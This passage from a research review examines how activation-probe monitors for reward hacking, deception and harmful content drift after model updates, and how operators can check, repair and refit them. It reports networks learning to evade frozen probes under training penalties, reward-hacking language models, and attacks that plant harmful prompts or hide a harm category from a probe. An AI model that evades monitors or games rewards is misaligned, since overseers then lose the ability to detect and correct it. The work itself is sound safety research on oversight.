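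How many new examples are needed depends on how much the forms of a behaviour resemble each other. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, and four other language models wrote the training conversations. Each property covered four to six kinds of case. Failures to follow an instruction, for example, included refusing without a reason, contradicting a supplied document and embellishing a text.

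Within one kind, the three properties were about equally easy to learn. A probe made half of its eventual gain in AUROC with a median of 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the kind it was tested on, or 9 to 17 real ones. The properties differed in how well examples of one kind prepared a probe for the others:

| Property | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others: synthetic / real text | Share of the gain kept when training lacks the tested kind: synthetic / real text |
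|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 / 0.87 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 / 0.75 | 90% / 76% |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 / 0.59 | 67% / 51% |

Instruction probes needed far more data than the other two kinds of probe. When the training set shrank from 590 examples to 80, instruction probes lost up to 0.21 AUROC, while the others lost a few hundredths.

An operator can run the same test on stored examples by sorting them into kinds, fitting a probe to one kind and scoring it on the rest. If the probe scores close to chance, a new form of the behaviour will probably need its own labels. This may well be true of reward hacking, since the deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* missed hardcoded answers that a probe fitted to programming examples detected perfectly. Checkervarty's result is encouraging because it shows that about ten examples of a new form can help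 a lot.

### Who should write the examples?

The labelled examples can be on-policy, meaning the monitored network wrote them, or off-policy, meaning people or other models did. Most synthetic text, which a language model writes on request, is off-policy.

On-policy examples match what the monitor will read, but they are scarce when an operator first needs them. GPT-OSS-20B originally hacked in five of 1,995 answers, and at that rate, collecting the 534 hacks that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used would have taken about 213,000 answers. On-policy hacks become plentiful only after the network has learned the hacking that the operator wanted to prevent.

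Synthetic text can be enough to find the signal. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Bergen and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The ordinary web text that strongly activated it included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, which is closely related to cheating but has little to do with the original code. Their probes also caught hacks that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and generalised well beyond their training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor likewise worked about as well with another model's synthetic hacks as with the trained network's own.

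Other evidence suggests that examples closer to the real behaviour work better. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, a probe fitted to outputs from earlier runs prevented hacking, while one fitted to other tasks mostly failed. The two sets of examples differed in task and type of hack as well as in who wrote them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy text. The labels were also unusually easy to obtain, because a program could detect whether an answer had overwritten the tests.

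Checkervarty's instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 when trained on 590 synthetic conversations. The generators had only a definition of the property and one pair of examples to imitate. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on text from the test distributions. The network therefore represented the property clearly, and the weakness was in the synthetic examples.

Who wrote the text probably matters most when the property concerns intent. A network reading someone else's lie may not be in the same state as when it lies itself, whereas a recipe for a weapon is dangerous whoever wrote it. Checkervarty cites a study by Kirch and colleagues (2026) that fits this. In that study, how researchers generated the data mattered most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form.

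*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a small direct comparison using activation oracles, language models trained to interpret another model's activations. Replacing web text with the interpreted model's own reasoning raised the oracles' score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three seeds. Oracles are much more complicated than probes, so this is only a hint that on-policy text gives a modest advantage.

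A reasonable compromise is to fit the probe mostly on varied synthetic text and save scarce on-policy labels for testing it. A gap in the fitting data then shows up as missed detections during testing. If the fitting and test data came from the same generator, they could share the gap, and the probe would appear to work.

### Repairs in order of the labels they need

An operator with the original labelled texts can refit the probe without labelling anything new. But *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) lists several reasons the texts may be unavailable: the operator may have deleted them, privacy rules may forbid moving them, or they may belong to another company. Several other repairs need less labelled data.

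#### Benign prompts only

To re-set a threshold, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the new network and finds the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 prompts, this is roughly the tenth-highest score. The probe's weights stay the same. Shire and Kim tried this on the nine cases that started from a base model, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

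Choosing a new threshold can't restore detection that the probe has lost. After Mistral-7B's update from base to Instruct, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before. In most of the other cases, detection stayed about the same or improved.

The result can be worse after training that attacks a model's safeguards. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples until they stopped refusing. Frozen probes still generally ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but with their old thresholds they often classified prompts little better than chance. Resetting the thresholds with benign prompts gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97. Two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have given an accuracy of 0.67.

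The stored prompts must also be benign. If ten of the 1,000 are harmful and score above all the others, the new threshold, set at the tenth-highest score, will be higher than every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim planted the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts in the stored set, the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. An attacker could do this deliberately, but accidentally labelling a few high-scoring harmful prompts as benign would also weaken the monitor.

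#### Unlabelled traffic

An operator can set the new threshold using live traffic instead of stored prompts, which requires no labels. The operator measures what share of traffic exceeded the old threshold and sets the new one so that the same share exceeds it. This works only if the share of harmful traffic stays constant. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten harmful ones, and the monitor flags four of those and ten benign prompts, 14 in all. If the next 1,000 include 50 harmful prompts, the monitor still flags only 14 prompts, so it can catch at most 28% of the harmful ones. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5% in this way, detection fell to between 20% and 23% on their main dataset.

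Re-estimating the average and spread of each activation coordinate works better with a balanced, labelled set than with mostly benign traffic. Many probes subtract the average activation of their training data, which is usually half harmful, so zero lies midway between the harmful and benign classes. Subtracting the average of mostly benign traffic instead moves zero to the middle of the benign prompts and raises their scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, this produced 5 to 24 times the intended number of false positives, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 times for a balanced, labelled set.

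If scores rise, either the traffic has become more harmful or the network has shifted. Unlabelled scores aren't always enough to tell which, and collecting more of them wouldn't solve that problem. Shire and Kim cite a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. The study proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be accurate for every update.

#### Mapping the new activations onto the old ones

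Another repair translates the new network's activations into the old network's coordinates. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through both checkpoints and fits a matrix A that approximately maps each new activation *h* to the corresponding old one. The old probe then takes A*h* as input. Since w·(A*h*) = (Aᵀw)·*h*, the operator can replace the probe's weights w with Aᵀw, which adds no computation at run time.

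Duan tested this on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. The monitor had gone stale in 111 of them, and the map repaired it in all 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the correspondence between the two networks.

Duan's definition of a repair was lenient. The map had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71. But typical results were much better. The privacy probes, which were the most fragile, had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

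Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and tested maps on two groups of public updates and one group of LoRA runs, with nine cases in each group. With ridge regression, which fits a general linear map and penalises large entries in its matrix A, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5, in either direction, in all nine cases of every group. With Procrustes maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, the rate was off by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases, respectively.

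Duan measured the ranking, while Shire and Kim measured the operating point, which can shift even when the ranking hardly changes. For example, if a map makes the spread of benign scores 10% too small, a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts flags about 0.5%. None of Shire and Kim's probes was stale by Duan's standards to begin with, so their rankings didn't need repair. An operator who uses a map should therefore treat it as a repair to the ranking and re-set the threshold afterwards on benign prompts.

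Duan's perfect record is also unlikely to hold everywhere. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study, *Fighting the Drift*, that followed probes through three stages of post-training. Maps closed much of the accuracy gap between the frozen and refitted probes, but sometimes fell short of the refitted probe and sometimes did worse than no repair. *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, which moves probes between different models using neutral text, finds that a closer match between the activations doesn't guarantee a more accurate probe. An operator therefore needs labelled examples to know whether a particular map worked.

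#### Anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map by changing what the probe reads. They choose 300 to 600 texts as anchors and describe each new activation by its angle to every anchor's activation:

rᵢ = arccos( *h*·*a*ᵢ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*a*ᵢ‖) ),

where *a*ᵢ is the activation for anchor i. Rotating the whole activation space leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe that reads the angles survives a rotation that would break an ordinary one. It has no such guarantee against stretching or shearing. In the main version of the method, *h* joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, so the operator doesn't have to choose a layer. After an update, the operator only has to run the unlabelled anchors through the new network.

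When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, these probes kept more of their accuracy than standard ones. They also worked, with some loss, on entirely different models. For harmful answers to one set of prompts, the average AUROC was 0.949 when the probe was trained and tested on the same model and 0.864 when it was tested on another. On a second set of prompts, the average fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The losses in detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate were larger.

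The method can also fail completely even when the network still represents the property. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem correctly had an AUROC of 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Anchors suit an operator who expects frequent updates and can plan for them, because the original probe has to be trained on angles.

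#### A few labels or a full refit

Duan also prepared repairs that use a few new labels, but never needed them because the maps met the criterion every time. We therefore can't tell from this benchmark when a few new labels are worth collecting. New labels are most valuable for new behaviour, which none of the label-free repairs can address. Someone who finds a new exploit can label a dozen examples, add them to the stored texts and refit the monitor.

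A full refit takes the most resources of any repair only if the stored texts are missing or out of date. Otherwise it requires one pass through the network and a little extra computation, and it usually recovers more than a map is guaranteed to. The new probe scores on its own scale, so the operator also has to set a new threshold.

### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples needed to fit a probe varies by orders of magnitude. Wu and Wei built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as two statements naming different branches of the military in which someone served. This prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising alarming vocabulary. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and found that for a network with N billion parameters and D labels it roughly follows

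E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N).

Here E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach on that network, however many labels it has, and B is a constant for the task and model family. The probe gets halfway from guessing to its best performance when D = B/√N, so a network four times as large needs half as many labels to reach that point.

For a probe that reads every layer to judge factual statements, B was about 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 family and 400 for the newer Qwen3.5. The measured halfway points for Qwen2.5 ranged from 8,200 labels for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. On several publicly available safety datasets, however, probes came close to their best performance with 32 labels. In some of those datasets, the wording gives away the answer, so a probe that learns quickly from them may have learned very little about the property it is meant to detect.

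A probe's design also affects how many labels it can use. On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe reading one token was more accurate than a probe reading every layer when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels, and less accurate when there were more.

#### Examples for the threshold and for checking

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many benign examples because so few of them cross the threshold. If the true rate is p and the operator tests n independent examples, the number of false alarms has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error r, and solving for n gives

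n = (1 − p)/(p r²).

The operator needs 0.99/(0.01 × 0.09) = 1,100 benign examples to estimate a 1% rate to within 30% (one standard error). Estimating the same rate to within 10% takes 9,900 examples, and estimating a 0.1% rate to within 30% takes about 11,100.

The same noise affects the choice of threshold. If an operator uses 1,000 benign prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the true rate will typically be off by about a third of a percentage point. Checking the new threshold requires a second set of benign prompts, because 1% of the first set exceed it by construction.

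Estimating the detection rate takes fewer examples. With 100 bad examples and a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. Halving it to 1.5 points takes 400 examples. These figures assume independent examples. If the 100 examples are ten paraphrases each of ten exploits, and the monitor treats all paraphrases of an exploit alike, the standard error is about 9.5 points.

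A single average can also hide the loss of one form of the behaviour. If a tenth of the examples involve poisons and the monitor stops detecting all of those, overall detection falls by only about 9 points. Shire and Kim tested a deliberate version, in which an attacker who controls an update hides one category of harm from the probe. They set aside 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each of three categories and looked for the largest fall in detection in any category. This check caught every successful attack, including three that their AUROC and false-positive checks both missed. It measured the size of the fall only roughly, as expected with so few examples.

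Finding bad examples can require labelling many more good ones. If 1% of a network's answers are deceptive, someone has to label about 10,000 random answers to find 100 deceptive ones. Labelling only the answers the monitor flags would take much less work, but would leave out every deceptive answer it misses. Stored and synthetic examples fill that gap for known forms of deception.

### The five arrangements compared

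For a property that is easy to detect, checking a probe takes more labelled text than fitting it. Freezing the probe therefore avoids only the smaller labelling task, because a frozen probe needs the same test examples as one that is refitted regularly. The arrangements differ more in which labels they can share than in how many they need. A co-trained probe's output is weak evidence that the network has improved, so its operator also needs labels for the network's current answers. A held-out monitor needs labels from a separate source, and its test set becomes less reliable as developers act on the results.

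The figures for checking assume a 1% false-positive rate, measured to within 30% of its value, and a detection rate near 90%, measured to within 3 percentage points. "Bad" means an example of the behaviour the monitor should catch.

| Arrangement | Initial labels | Recurring labels | Labels reserved for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Hundreds for an easy property, thousands for a hard one | None | 1,100 benign examples, and 100 bad ones for each form of the behaviour |
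| Scheduled refit | Same as a frozen probe, with the texts kept | None for known forms; about ten or more for each new form | Same as a frozen probe, and never used in a refit |
| Co-trained probe | Same as a scheduled refit; 1,500 in the harmfulness experiments | Same as a scheduled refit | Same as a scheduled refit, plus a random sample of the network's current answers |
| Group of probes | A set for each form that a probe specialises in; one shared set if they don't specialise | Same as a scheduled refit, for each specialised probe | 1,100 benign examples for the combined alarm, and 100 bad ones for each form |
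| Held-out monitor | A separate set, labelled by different people or another method | Same as a scheduled refit, but from the separate source | Same numbers as a frozen probe, from the separate source, with replacements as the set wears out |

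## How often should a monitor be checked and refitted?

No published study appears to have established how often a monitor should be checked or refitted, or to have repeated the same training run with different refit intervals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared probes refitted after every update with probes that were never refitted, but tested no intervals in between. Ustaomeroglu and Qu say that longer experiments are needed to establish when a monitor needs updating. For now, operators have to choose an interval from indirect evidence.

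Checking and refitting need separate schedules because they take different amounts of compute. The last section suggested using 1,200 labelled texts for a check. Wong and colleagues' programming runs generated more answers than that in five steps, and a network reads a finished text much faster than it writes one. Checking every 100 steps would therefore add at most a few percent to the compute for such a run.

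Refitting produces a new monitor, which needs its own threshold and its own check. It takes a lot of compute when the labels depend on the network. To fit their probe for task success, Liu and colleagues first had the model answer about 29,500 training questions eight times each. A few hundred newly graded questions would be enough to check that probe for a large fall in AUROC.

### A rough comparison of refit intervals

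Liu and colleagues' results are the closest to a comparison of refit intervals, although they didn't set out to make one. They fitted a new probe every 200,000 steps during Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and tested each one on all later checkpoints, so their figures show roughly how well different refit schedules would have worked. The table averages AUROC over the seven checkpoints after step 200,000, assuming the operator always uses the latest probe from an earlier checkpoint.

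| Refits after the first fit at step 200,000 | Transformer probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| One, at step 800,000 | 0.762 | 0.625 |
| Every 400,000 steps | 0.763 | 0.631 |
| Every 200,000 steps | 0.766 | 0.640 |

For the transformer probe, a single refit achieves 78% of the improvement from refitting every 200,000 steps. The LoRA probe gains more from extra refits because it goes stale faster. Even on the most frequent schedule, its AUROC averages 0.034 below that of a probe fitted to the checkpoint being tested, compared with 0.007 for the transformer probe. The best interval therefore depends on the probe as well as the network. These figures come from one pretraining run and a property unrelated to safety, so the step counts won't carry over to a deception probe during reinforcement learning.

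### How quickly monitors have failed

The experiments in earlier sections give very different lifetimes for monitors that stayed frozen:

| How training used the score | Length of training | What happened to the monitor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss penalty | About 5 updates | Harmful answers crossed to the benign side | *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* |
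| Loss penalty | 50 updates | AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 | Fel and colleagues |
| Loss penalty | 720 steps | Hacking stayed low for roughly 300 steps; by the end, stored hacks raised no alarms | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
| Reward penalty | Within 200 steps | Scores on identical text began to fall | Wong and colleagues |
| Reward penalty | 720 steps | Monitor still caught nearly all stored hacks | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
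| Not used; supervised fine-tuning | 25 steps | False-positive rate reached 21 times its target at the worst layer | Shire and Kim |
| Not used; reinforcement learning | 360 steps | Monitor still separated hacking tokens from others, with an AUROC of 0.995 | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
| Not used; reinforcement learning | Up to 2,400 steps | Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
| Not used; pretraining | More than 1.2 million steps | AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.751 for one probe and from 0.67 to 0.57 for another | Liu and colleagues |

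The number of answers used per step varies across these experiments. Five updates in the first row used 80 answers, while 200 of Wong and colleagues' steps used 51,200. The outcomes differ too, so the table is most useful for comparing orders of magnitude. A loss penalty can defeat a frozen probe before an operator would normally save a checkpoint, whereas a monitor that only affects the reward may last for hundreds of steps.

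### What sets the pace

How training uses the score matters most. Let θ be the network's weights and z the monitor's score on some text. A small weight change Δθ changes the score by about

Δz = ∇z · Δθ.

If training lowers z directly, by plain gradient descent with learning rate η and penalty weight λ, then Δθ = −ηλ∇z and

Δz = −ηλ‖∇z‖².

This is never positive, so each step lowers the score and the reductions accumulate. With a reward penalty, the weights move along the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, as in the formula from Fel and colleagues. The score can then rise or fall, depending on how that gradient aligns with ∇z, and the changes accumulate only if they stay in the same direction. Wong and colleagues found more drift when the monitor supplied more of the reward, so frequent or heavy penalties are a reason to check more often.

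The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. Shire and Kim trained their adapters at 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the rate in the harmfulness experiments. If successive steps mostly point the same way, an operator who varies the learning rate during training could schedule checks by the sum of the learning rates since the last check instead of the number of steps. Ten steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ would count the same as 40 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on monitors.

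A KL penalty slows changes in what the network writes, which usually limits changes in its activations too. But it doesn't measure activations, and a network can rotate them while producing the same text. Even with a KL penalty, the models in the harmfulness experiments evaded the frozen probes, and Wong and colleagues saw drift. A small KL divergence alone isn't a good reason to check the monitor less often.

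### Three triggers

A fixed schedule, such as a check every 100 steps, is simple and can catch slow drift that isn't tied to any particular event. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much the network has changed. In a long run with a falling learning rate, the later checks may be unnecessary, while at the start of fine-tuning, 100 steps may be far too long to wait between checks.

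Some of this evidence better supports checking monitors after particular training events. Duan recommends re-checking them by default after any fine-tuning, including LoRA, and doing lightweight spot checks after quantization. The start of supervised fine-tuning deserves particular attention. Shire and Kim's frozen probe produced 5.9 times as many false positives on OLMo-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning as it did on the base model. The next two post-training stages each changed the false-positive rate by no more than 6%. In *Fighting the Drift*, most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes also appeared after the supervised stage.

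The OLMo comparison is complicated because the base model read raw text and the fine-tuned one read a chat format. A new chat format or default system prompt should therefore also trigger a check, since either can change the activations even if the weights stay the same. Changing hardware seems to matter much less. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU, and the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

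Scheduling checks around events doesn't help in the middle of a long reinforcement-learning run, because no event marks when the network discovers a new hack. A measured signal can respond to such a change if it affects how the network processes the stored texts. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check is a good candidate because it needs only benign prompts, but its reliability varied between updates. For Qwen2.5-7B's update from base to instruct, it flagged only about one in three of the layers where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged two of the three layers where the rate had changed by less than that.

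The result of a check also depends on which prompts it uses. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on an ordinary set of benign prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many safe prompts that sounded harmful. The stored set should therefore include difficult benign prompts, scored separately so that the easy ones don't hide a change.

These triggers work best together, because a measurement still needs a schedule. Steps and events can determine when to check the probe, and the result can determine whether to refit it. If only the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If labelled bad examples no longer rank above benign ones, the probe needs repair. A probe used in a loss penalty is an exception, because waiting for a failed check could leave the network training against a useless probe. If a frozen probe fails after about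 five updates, refitting every ten updates would leave it useless for roughly half the run.

### Calculating an interval

An operator who knows how quickly scores are falling can estimate how long a monitor will last. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that harmful answers score on average 1.674 standard deviations above the threshold, as in the earlier example, so the monitor catches 95% of them. To catch 85%, the average must stay 1.036 standard deviations above it. If scores fall by 0.2 standard deviations every 100 steps, the monitor lasts

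(1.674 − 1.036)/0.002 ≈ 320 steps.

Waiting until step 320 to check could be too late, because the rate of 0.2 is an estimate. Suppose the operator re-scores 100 harmful canaries at step 100 and finds that their scores have fallen by 0.2 on average. If the change varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of this average is 0.05. The true fall could be 0.15 or 0.25 per 100 steps, which would put the deadline at step 425 or step 255. A second check at step 200 would make the estimate more precise and leave time to refit before step 250.

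This calculation fails if scores drop suddenly. Suppose they fall by another standard deviation just after the check at step 100. Detection drops to 68%, and the operator doesn't find out until the next check at step 200. At 256 answers a step, the network writes about 25,000 answers in the meantime, and the monitor misses almost a third of the harmful ones.

Real drift was this uneven in Shire and Kim's safety-preference adapters, although in their case the false-positive rate rose. At the layer their probe used, the average activation for benign prompts had moved by about 0.80 standard deviations per coordinate in the 25-step adapter, but only 0.35 in the 100-step adapter and 0.39 in the 400-step one. Linear extrapolation from the first 25 steps would have predicted a movement of 3.2 standard deviations by step 100, about nine times the actual figure. An operator who first checked at step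 100 would have missed the largest movement.

Early checks should therefore be closer together than later ones. Checking at steps 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 takes five checks, while checking every 25 steps up to step 400 takes 16. But the gaps can't keep doubling, because some changes come late. In Wong and colleagues' runs, scores on identical text fell only after hacking had become common. A sharp rise in reward, or a sudden change in the length or style of answers, is a good reason for an unscheduled check.

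### Which monitors should be checked first?

An operator with many monitors may not have time to check all of them after every update. Duan trained models to predict which monitors would degrade, using only information available before anyone tested the updated network. This included the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations.

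When the operator could re-check only 30% of the cells, ranking them by predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing. Picking cells at random would catch about 30% of the drops.

Duan also tested the predictor on cases unlike its training cases, and compared it with lookup tables of average degradation, such as the average for each combination of update and layer. Duan scored them by Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC. A perfect ranking has a correlation of 1, and a random one about 0. Duan required the predictor to beat the best lookup table by at least 0.05.

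| Left out when fitting the predictor | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

The predictor did not meet its target on an unseen model, which is the case that matters most to an operator with a new network. Its ranking was still informative, with a correlation of 0.669, but a simple table did almost as well. Duan had only two models, so the predictor had to generalise from one to the other.

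The largest gain may be partly an artefact. Duan counted separate and merged LoRA adapters as different families, although nearly the same cells failed under both. When Duan left out one of these families, the predictor could still learn from its near-copy. The gain measured with one update left out has the same problem.

Duan says the predictor is for triage, not certification. A low predicted risk is a reason to check a monitor later, but it isn't evidence that the monitor works. For a new model, an operator could start with a simple ranking based on Duan's averages, which gives checks after fine-tuning priority over checks after quantization, and narrow properties such as personal information priority over broad ones.

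### The costs of refitting often

Refitting after every update multiplies the amount of text the network has to process. The harmfulness experiments processed the same 1,500 stored answers for each of 50 updates, 75,000 in total, and trained the linear probe for 100,000 steps overall. On the same schedule, one of Wong and colleagues' 400-step runs would process 600,000 stored answers in addition to its 102,400 new ones. Refitting every 50 steps would reduce the 600,000 to 12,000.

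Reusing labels avoids the cost of new annotation, but every refit then repeats the labels' mistakes and gaps. Frequent refits can also make the test set less reliable. An operator who uses the same test texts to accept or reject 20 new probes gains up to 20 bits of information about those texts, more than enough to make the worst-case guarantee useless in the earlier example of 500 deceptive texts.

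When the probe's score affects training, each refit also changes what the network is trained to do. This need not disrupt GRPO within a single step, because the same probe scores all the answers being compared. But after a refit between steps, an answer that used to get a good reward may get a poor one. Some change in the probe is useful, since it stops the network from settling just beyond a fixed boundary. But if refitted probes differ for accidental reasons, such as the random order of their training data, the network receives inconsistent feedback.

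Frequent refits also make alarm rates hard to compare over time, as with a co-trained probe. Suppose alarms fall from 3% of answers to 2% just after a refit. The operator can find out why by running the old and new probes on the same current answers. If the old probe still flags 3% and the new one flags 2%, the refit caused the drop. If both flag 2%, the answers or the network's activations have changed, and labelled examples can help the operator tell which. Running the original frozen probe as well takes almost no extra compute and provides one continuous record, although that record becomes less reliable as the network drifts.
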